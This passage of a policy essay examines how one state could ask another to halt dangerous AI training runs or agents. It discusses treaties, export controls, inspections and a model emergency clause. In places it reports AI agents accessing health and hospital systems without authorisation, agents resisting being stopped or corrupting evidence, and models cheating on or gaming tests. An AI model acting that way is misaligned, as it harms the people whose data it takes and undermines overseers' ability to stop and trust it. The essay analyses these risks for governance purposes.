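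A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that he wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. The warning would come from the host state, not from the state that fears the danger. This would be like the American inspector calling Mexico to say that an American well was flowing. Mexico would welcome the warning but would have no say in what happened next.

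Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The AI agreement Bessent announced afterwards was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. The two countries' armed forces also plan a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), but that is separate from the AI channel.

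Just before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, and neither government appears to have published rules for it since. Nothing published provides for more than warnings. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* comes closest to suggesting more. It reports Bessent as saying that future talks could cover protocols for responding to uncontrollable AI agents, and such a protocol might include a right to request a stop. For now, either government can ask the other to stop something, as it always could, but the other has no duty to answer.

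### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least 72 days after it happened and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out.

Stopping the agent would have done the most good in June, when it could have been cut off before it opened the files. But nobody knew enough to ask for that. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and an Australian administrator who noticed odd traffic would probably have seen only an internet address, not the name of a model. The fastest way for her to respond would have been to block the address or take the portal offline, which she could have done without foreign help.

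Although OpenAI knew about the breach in August, Australia did not yet know, so it could not ask OpenAI to do anything. Halting the agent would have achieved little anyway, because it had presumably finished its task weeks before. A wider stop could have covered other agents with the same tools, although OpenAI had already paused many of its internet-connected workloads after the Hugging Face break-in. It would have been more useful to ask OpenAI to keep its records, list the files the agent had copied and account for every copy.

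Australia could not have made a request until 10 September. It might then have asked OpenAI to halt all training with internet access until the cause was clear. That request would probably not have applied to the incident behind OpenAI's pause ten days later, because the model involved was already supposed to have restricted internet access. A request to halt every agent able to run code might have applied to it, but Australia would have had trouble justifying such a broad halt on the evidence of one breach in June.

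It is also unclear who should have received the request. Australia and the United States have no agreement that names an official to receive such requests, so the message would have gone through diplomats, the two countries' cybersecurity agencies or straight to OpenAI. The company could have acted within the hour, whereas an American official would first have had to find a law authorizing an order to the company.

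Two existing legal routes come close to letting one country stop dangerous AI work in another. Australia and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires members to keep a contact point open day and night. Under Article 29, one member can ask another to have computer data preserved quickly for a criminal investigation. Australia could have used this to protect OpenAI's records, but not to stop an agent. Australia could also have tried suing in an American court under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows injunctions against unauthorised access to computers. It would have had to show that the access was intentional, which is difficult when the company did not know what its program was doing.

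The US–China channel would depend on the same first step, because Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident that the company has not reported. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the law's definition of these incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the opening of some health files might not count. The emergency office also has no duty to tell Australia.

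The threshold for reporting matters as much as the deadline. Triolo suggested that the channel should cover an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country, including breaches like the one in Australia. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither government would have had to report the Medicare breach under that test. Triolo's lower threshold would produce many more alerts, mostly about minor intrusions, but it would also capture the early cases that show how agents escape.

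### What governments can order at home

A request to stop dangerous AI work is of little use if the government that receives it has no power to act. Existing powers mostly concern who may use or sell a model.

| Law or bill | What it lets a government do | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Probably not before release |
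| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Suspend a service offered to the public | No |
| US export controls | Restrict foreigners' access to chips and technology | Only if the project needs American chips or technology |
| US Communications Act, section 706 | Close wire communication facilities in war or under threat of war | It might cut the data centre's connections |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Seek a court order against a developer that had to be able to shut down completely | Yes, through a court |

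Article 93 allows the European Commission to "request" these measures from a company, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores the request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can use these powers against an American company that offers its model in Europe. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission probably could not halt the training of a model not yet offered in Europe.

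The Act also contains something close to a stop request. Under Article 88, a national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers when the authority needs that help to do its own work. A Spanish regulator worried about an American model could therefore ask the Commission to have it withdrawn. The Commission may refuse, and governments outside the EU have no right to make this request.

In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The most likely legal basis for such a measure is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the regulations that implement it, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if both people are in California, and the Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter. These rules may not cover people who only send questions to a model, because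 the department has traditionally treated using software over a network differently from receiving a copy. Restricting who can use a model also does not restrict training.

Export controls can reach further when the project is abroad. AsiaOne reported that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. This means the United States can cut off a Chinese training run in a third country without asking either government. This works only if the project depends on American technology, and Bessent noted that China is trying to build its own chips.

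No American statute seems to clearly authorize an official to halt a training run because it is dangerous. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require government testing of advanced systems, but it would punish companies for deploying an untested system, not for training one. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. For now, an American official who received an Australian request to stop a training run would have to rely mainly on persuading OpenAI.

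### A treaty with the power to pause training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group, wants governments to ban superintelligence, which its draft treaty defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI offers the draft as an illustration and describes many of its numbers as guesses.

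The treaty would create an international agency with an Executive Council of 15 countries. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, and most decisions would need a simple majority. The agency would continuously monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The rules for a training run depend on how many operations it uses:

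- Below 10²² operations, nobody needs permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, the host state must report the run in advance and hand over the training code. The agency has 30 days to object and can extend that period.
- Above 10²⁴, training is banned, with exceptions that need a two-thirds vote of the Council.

If monitoring of a permitted run shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can order a pause of that run or of a whole class of runs. The draft does not name the official who gives the order. Work resumes when the agency considers it safe, so the host state gives up a decision that the US–Mexico agreement leaves to it. The agency also needs little evidence, because the danger does not have to be imminent and a reasonable official could find almost any surprising result worrisome.

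If the agency cannot be sure that a cluster is free of banned work, the chips must be switched off and inspectors must check that they stay off. The agency's Director-General may also lower the training limits at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. He could in effect stop all training runs already under way by lowering the limits below their size.

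Under the draft, a government that suspects a hidden project can ask for a challenge inspection. The Council must approve the request by majority vote on the basis of "credible information", and the host state then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Access is much faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention does not require the accuser to win a vote first. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of approved people, but the draft has no provision for a state that rejects everyone.

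Even 24 hours could be too long. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours at full speed. A hidden cluster would probably be smaller, because 100,000 chips use as much power as a town. A cluster of 5,000 chips would take about 56 hours to reach the limit, so the inspectors might arrive in time if the Council voted within a day.

If a state refuses to cooperate, another state can raise a formal concern. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort, but in an emergency a state may act on "credible evidence"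 without trying anything else first. The draft does not clearly require the state to wait for the Council's recommendation.

The draft would permit such actions against countries that never joined, but this provision is legally weak because a treaty cannot take away the rights of states outside it. The UN Charter, which overrides other treaties, permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is hard to describe as an armed attack. The drafters argue that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to act before an attack. Some governments have made similar arguments about nuclear weapons, but most international lawyers accept them only when an attack is imminent, if at all.

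### Alarms that no government has to raise

MIRI's challenge inspections usually depend on one government being willing to accuse another, although the agency's own analysts can also bring information to the Council. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre, want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically. Inspections would then no longer depend on a government daring to accuse a country with a powerful protector.

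One proposal is a worldwide monitoring network that would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and traffic to cloud services, as well as measurements volunteered by operators. Suppose a data centre has declared that it only answers customers' questions, and its power use is normally 60 megawatts, varying with the time of day. If its consumption rose to 140 megawatts and stayed there for a week, it would look more like training. Under an agreed rule, that reading would trigger an inspection without a vote or a complaint. The host state could not easily call the inspection a political attack, because it had accepted the rule before anyone knew which states would be inspected.

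The proposal covers only inspections. Someone would still have to decide whether to stop the work, and a powerful state could instead pressure whoever makes that decision.

False alarms would also be a problem. If the network checked 500 data centres every day and wrongly flagged one check in a thousand, it would order about 180 needless inspections a year. A stricter trigger would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real cases, and the governments that set it would have reasons to choose one that rarely caught them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the trigger for later work. Inspectors would also be hard to recruit. The same paper notes that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

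The trigger would also have missed the Medicare breach. One agent opening files on a distant server uses very little power and might look like ordinary web traffic. Automatic triggers are better suited to finding undeclared training runs than to spotting dangerous behaviour by a model that a company runs openly.

### The case against

The US government rejects any agreement that would slow AI development. According to VOA, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. Before the September summit, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China has been less blunt. Xi wants AI to stay under human control, and his foreign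 ministry favours a central role for the United Nations, but neither position commits China to admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres.

American and Chinese leaders have each suspected that a slowdown would help the other country. Trump called fears of human extinction a conspiracy to give China the advantage. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and cooperation with China, the Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused him of fearmongering to help the United States. Neither suspicion is foolish, because a pause helps whoever is better at cheating, and neither government can yet check how the other is using its chips.

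In November, Bessent made the more specific argument that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against cyberattacks using dangerous Chinese models. He has a point, since the abilities that help a model break into a network also help its owner find the weaknesses first. But a one-night stop at one company would hardly affect that lead. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

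Another objection is that an inspector allowed near a model's weights might work for a rival government. MIRI's draft would require inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information, but that promise would not persuade a government that expected espionage. Triolo raised a similar concern about the US–China channel. Although it would only carry warnings, he thought its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

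People disagree about MIRI's draft treaty mainly because they disagree about how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. Its drafters think this is so likely that an agency able to switch off any large cluster on earth is justified. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand might still accept some of the treaty because the possible loss is so great, but this makes sense only if the treaty makes disaster less likely overall. Several of the countries with the most AI chips also have nuclear weapons, and a strike on one of their data centres could start the kind of war that a stop request is supposed to make unnecessary.

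## Whether the oil and gas procedure would work for large computing projects

Two governments could copy the US–Mexico emergency clause into a short treaty on AI without setting up a worldwide agency. The argument that a clause written for oil wells would suit computing projects has seven premises:

1. The two states agree on what counts as dangerous.
2. Inspectors can get in, and can recognise the danger when they see it.
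3. The host state's regulator has the power to order a halt.
4. The danger shows before the harm is done.
5. A short halt is cheap and easy to reverse.
6. The inspecting state gains little from a false alarm.
7. Somebody can check that the work has stopped.

All seven roughly hold for a platform on a shared field. For a computing project, legislators could create the missing legal power, and the cost of a short halt and the task of checking it both look manageable. It is much harder to recognise a dangerous model, to do so in time, and to trust a request from a rival.

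### Standards, legal powers, cost and checking

Britain and Norway needed only to agree on what counts as a dangerous well, but governments have no such agreement about AI. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, notes that people do not yet universally see AI as dangerous, as they do nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments that disagree about whether AI is dangerous could still start a safety clause with acts they all reject. Breaking into a hospital's computers, for example, is a crime in both the United States and China, and neither government would tolerate it from a foreign AI agent.

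The legal power to order a halt is mostly missing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume. Congress could create the power by statute, as it passed a law to carry out the hydrocarbon agreement.

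Governments can also act quickly under laws written for other purposes. When the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. A 12-hour pause in training costs about as much as an idle night on an offshore platform, but this order cut off all Fable 5 users for almost three weeks. A stop request should therefore name the particular run or agent that has to halt.

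Power meters and job logs can help confirm that a training run has paused. It is harder to confirm that AI agents have stopped. Perez points out that a capable agent, unlike a moving train, can work out how people intend to stop it and act to prevent them. It can also corrupt the evidence they rely on, so an operator's assurance that it has ordered the agents to stop is not enough. But if the agents are attacking computers in the inspecting state, that state can check for itself whether the attack has ended.

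### Letting an inspector see inside

An inspector on an oil platform may learn something about the reservoir, but one who copied a model's weights would give a rival government the whole model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes limiting inspections to the largest clusters and designing them to protect trade secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe automated tests that would examine a company's models, code and data and reveal to the other state only whether they comply. They warn that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against serious attempts to cheat.

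Even if these tests worked, they would suit routine checks better than emergencies. A yes-or-no test covers only a question that the two governments agreed on in advance, while the Mexican inspector is useful partly because she may notice something that nobody thought to ask about.

That requires a person on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as feasible today, but notes that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Evaluators who work permanently inside a laboratory would provide some of that monitoring. Amodei proposed such evaluators in September, and OpenAI committed to the same arrangement. If the evaluators belonged to a neutral organisation, a treaty could let them alert a foreign government to a danger without handing over the model's weights.

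The procedure would not work for military projects. No government is likely to open a secret military data centre to anyone with a duty to warn foreigners. The clause would probably have to exclude those projects, although they may include some of the most dangerous systems.

### When experts see the same results and disagree

The June order led to this kind of disagreement. The US government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Perez thinks the dispute was mainly about who should make the final decision on the model's safety. If a company and its own government can't agree on that, a foreign inspector has little chance of persuading either.

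Inspectors often had an easier task under older treaties. Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it in a factory is strong evidence of a violation. But the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of checking for a substance.

Suppose a model in training breaks into a simulated power company in 6 of 20 attempts. Two experts could agree on the test results and still disagree about the danger. One is alarmed because a real attacker could keep trying. The other is less worried because the simulated company had no security staff and a model already on sale succeeded 5 times.

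The two inspectors in the pressure gauge dispute both thought the danger was high enough to justify a stop. The AI experts may disagree much more widely. If a halt costs $3 million and would prevent a $10 billion disaster, it is worth the money when the chance of disaster is above 0.03 per cent. One expert might put that chance at 1 per cent and another at 0.001 per cent, so only the first would stop the run.

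More testing may not resolve their disagreement. A model can behave differently when it is being tested, so a low score is weak evidence of safety. According to Perez, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat.

The best remedy is probably to agree on a list of danger signs before anyone has a particular model to defend. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes three that should trigger an international response even if no harm has occurred: a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, its weights leave the developer's control, or the developer loses control of the model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization, whose members must report any case of smallpox.

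Even with a list of signs, experts could still disagree about whether an answer about a virus helps someone make a weapon, and a company could train its model to avoid the listed signs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the list would also need frequent revision.

### Warning signs that come too late

A well usually gives some warning, but AI agents can do damage before anyone knows whose they are. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July break-in without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. For those four days, a foreign government in Hugging Face's position would not have known which country to ask.

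Perez also had two AI models from rival laboratories classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the technical means to stop agentic systems were mostly missing. With deepfakes and fraud, somebody could often have intervened, but no one had clear authority to do so. A new right to request a stop would help with the lack of authority but not with the lack of technical means.

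These figures probably make early stops look rarer than they are. The database collects reports of harm, so an operator who notices a problem and quietly switches the system off may never appear in it.

Gomez and colleagues set three conditions for raising an alarm before any harm has occurred: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and no single organisation can see both the source of the risk and the harm. The last condition is a good reason for an international channel, because a laboratory may see only what its agent was told to do while a foreign hospital sees only that its records are disappearing. But requiring a high probability of harm seems too strict for a stop of a few hours, because the Mexican inspector would have to let the well flow until a blowout was likely.

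### What a rival gains from a false alarm

When an AI project is stopped, the inspecting state may gain whatever the host state loses, unlike when work stops on a shared oil field. Baker and colleagues observe that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage, and a state could use stop requests to impose such restraint on another. If a government could demand a 24-hour stop every other day, it could halve the speed of a rival's training run.

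Limiting the number of requests solves much of this problem. Four one-day stops a year would take up about 1 per cent of the rival's time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains another version of MIRI's draft treaty, sets a similar limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Twenty one-day stops would take up 5.5 per cent of the year, which a company in a close race might find intolerable.

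Even with a limit, a government could time its request to do the most harm. A single day's delay could matter a great deal during a military crisis or just before a launch. The threat of retaliation gives the United States and China some protection from each other, because each has large projects that the other could stop. A country with no large project has less to fear from retaliation, so the treaty should also make it pay for an abusive request.

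It would be easier to start with friendly governments, as the oil and gas treaties did. Chennery and colleagues recommend that near-term agreements focus on bilateral oversight of laboratories by governments, while countries build the foundations of an international inspectorate. A treaty between Britain and the United States would be far easier to negotiate than one between the United States and China, but it would not cover the rivalry that worries most people.

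### A model clause

No published proposal appears to apply the oil and gas emergency clauses to AI, but some come close to letting one country stop work in another. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, medium-sized training runs need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country can block the other's run by refusing to sign. Once the run has started, either country can veto an order to pause it, so the host's consent seems to matter more after the run begins than before.

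Baker and colleagues suggest "precautionary pauses", in which one state could demand that another switch off some or all of its AI clusters during an investigation. They reserve these pauses for extreme cases. When the evidence is ambiguous, their proposal would begin with a request for clarification, followed by an investigation of a particular site and then more intrusive checks.

The clause below is an illustration and comes from no treaty.

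1. *Scope.* This clause covers any AI system that a large computing project trains, tests or runs, including an agent that has escaped its operator's control. It does not cover military projects.
2. *Duty officers.* Each state shall keep an officer on call at all hours, and its law shall give that officer the power to order a stop.
3. *Threshold.* The inspecting state's officer may request a stop if it appears to that officer that an AI system is acting without permission in computers in the inspecting state, or shows a danger sign listed in the annex. The stop must also appear necessary to avert or limit death, serious injury or significant damage to essential services, before ordinary consultations could do so.
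4. *Duty to act.* Within one hour, the host state's officer shall order the operator to halt the activity named in the request, unless the request is plainly groundless. The operator shall preserve all records and keep safety systems running.
5. *Reporting.* Both officers shall report a stop to both governments within four hours. An officer who refuses a request shall send both governments written reasons within 30 minutes.
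6. *Maximum length.* The order lapses after 24 hours unless the review panel extends it, to seven days at most. A state may make four requests a year and may not repeat one without new evidence.
7. *Independent review.* The two states shall appoint three technical experts before any emergency. The experts' decisions bind both states. If no competent officer would have made a request or a refusal, the state responsible shall pay for the resulting loss.
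8. *Resumption.* The host state decides when work restarts. Until the order lapses, it may allow a restart only after the operator has completed the agreed checks and both states have the results.

As in the US–Mexico agreement, an officer of the host state gives the order, because few governments would let a foreign official give orders to a data centre. Under that agreement, the emergency clause can become unavailable if someone answers the telephone, whereas the procedure for computing projects requires the duty officer to answer. The host state must also give that officer the legal power to act. This requirement replaces the phrase "as authorized under national law", which a host state might use as an excuse not to act.

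Like the British–Norwegian clause, the threshold specifies the person to whom the danger must appear. It replaces the environmental damage in the US–Mexico clause with damage to essential services. The exception for plainly groundless requests adopts the compromise reading of that clause, so the host's officer can reject an obvious abuse but can't refuse merely because he judges the danger differently.

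The four-hour deadline also comes from the US–Mexico agreement. The deadline for reporting a refusal, the maximum length and the bar on repeated requests fill gaps in the oil and gas clauses. The panel's decisions are binding, like those of the British–Norwegian Conciliation Board, but the panel can act sooner because its members are already appointed. The host state still decides when work resumes, as under the US–Mexico agreement, but it can't restart the work immediately without showing the other side any results.

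### Agents in a hospital network

Suppose Canada and the United States have adopted this clause. At 3.00 one morning, staff at a hospital in Toronto find an unknown program copying passwords. At 3.20 they disconnect two servers, but by then the program has passwords for ten other hospitals. Its messages contain the name of a test account at an American AI laboratory.

At 3.30 the Canadian duty officer asks her American counterpart to halt every agent connected to that account. He calls the laboratory, which confirms that the account is running agents with internet access. At 4.15 he orders the laboratory to stop the agents, cancel their passwords and keep the records. By 4.25 the hospitals see no more traffic from the agents. Both officers report by 8.15.

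The clause works well here because the Canadian officer has evidence of the intrusion in Canada, which the laboratory can quickly compare with its own logs. She doesn't need to enter the data centre or judge how capable the model is. A false alarm would gain her government little, since the request stops only one test, not the laboratory's main training run. Canada can also check compliance from its own side of the border.

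The hospital could have protected itself by disconnecting more servers, but that would not have protected the other ten. Only the operator can shut down all the agents, but the order would not stop a program that an agent had already started on someone else's computer. Without the account name, the Canadian officer would not have known whom to call.

### An alarming test during training

Suppose a British inspector works at an American laboratory under the same clause. Halfway through a training run, she sees that the model answers questions about altering a virus better than most specialists. The laboratory's biologists say that the answers are in textbooks and that growing the virus is the hard part. The model has no internet access and has not harmed anyone.

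She can make the request only if the annex lists this result as a danger sign. Suppose it does, the American officer orders a halt, and the panel extends it to seven days. The halt doesn't affect the saved copy of the model. The experts are also unlikely to settle within a week what a malicious amateur could do with the model's advice, because finding out would probably take months of laboratory work. On the eighth day the order lapses and the run may continue, with the experts still divided.

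She also has to explain her concern to London, which means revealing something about an unreleased model. If the two governments were rivals, the host would wonder whether she wanted to prevent a disaster or delay a competitor.

The case isn't urgent unless the laboratory is about to release the model or connect it to the internet. She would do better to ask for an undertaking that the laboratory won't do either until independent experts have tested the model. The ordinary procedure is enough for that, and training could continue in the meantime as long as the laboratory kept later versions under the same restrictions.

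MIRI's researchers would object that continuing is the real danger. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. If he is right, the model might become uncontrollable before the next test. But an emergency clause requires a sign of danger, and he worries that there may not be one. His argument therefore supports a standing limit on training rather than a 24-hour stop.

### Councils, triggers and company promises

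| Procedure | Speed | Proof required | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop request under the model clause | About an hour | Signs that appear to justify a stop | Delaying a rival |
| Collective body | Days to months | Enough to win a vote | Members protect their allies |
| Automatic trigger | Minutes | A reading above an agreed limit | Faked readings, or work kept just below the limit |
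| Company commitments | Minutes to hours | Whatever convinces the company | The company ignores a costly warning |
| Threat of sabotage | Depends on the attacker | Whatever convinces the attacker | A false alarm starts a war |

A collective body would suit the virus case better than the hospital case, because it has time to hear experts but acts slowly. In the North Korean case, 16 days passed between the request for an inspection and the IAEA Board's decision that access was urgent.

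An automatic trigger could halt a run as soon as it exceeded an agreed size, without the need for an accusation. The trigger would miss the agents in the hospital, and would have missed the Medicare breach. A system that can switch off data centres is also an attractive target for hackers and governments that want to misuse it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would reduce that danger but make the system much slower to act.

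Companies can act fastest because they control the systems. Two laboratories could each promise to halt an agent when the other reports it, which would be far quicker to arrange than a treaty. Voluntary arrangements sometimes work even when the company objects, as when OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request in June 2026. But a promise between competitors is least likely to hold when a stop would be most expensive, and outsiders such as the hospital in Toronto would have no right to invoke it.

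### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage needs no consent from the host state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state aggressively tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert operations to spoil a training run and ending with physical attacks on data centres. Because each government would know this, none would try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive the retaliation.

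MAIM is designed for rivals, so it doesn't depend on the trust that a stop request needs. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. Critics doubt that either condition would hold. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. A state could therefore fail to notice a dangerous project, or attack a harmless one by mistake.

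Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), written for RAND, an American research institute. One of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

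Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to the critics that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an advantage that nobody could overcome. They argue that governments would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make those threats predictable. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who hopes the threats will never arise, but it doesn't make MAIM useful against accidents, since the agents in the Toronto hospital aren't part of anyone's bid for dominance. A mistaken attack on a data centre could also kill people and bring retaliation, whereas a mistaken stop request wastes a day of computing.

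Rivals that threatened sabotage could still ask for a 24-hour halt and an explanation before attacking a training run that alarmed them. But the host state would then know that an attack might follow, and it would have a day to copy the weights to a safer place. A government determined to destroy the project would have less reason to ask first than one that was less committed to doing so.
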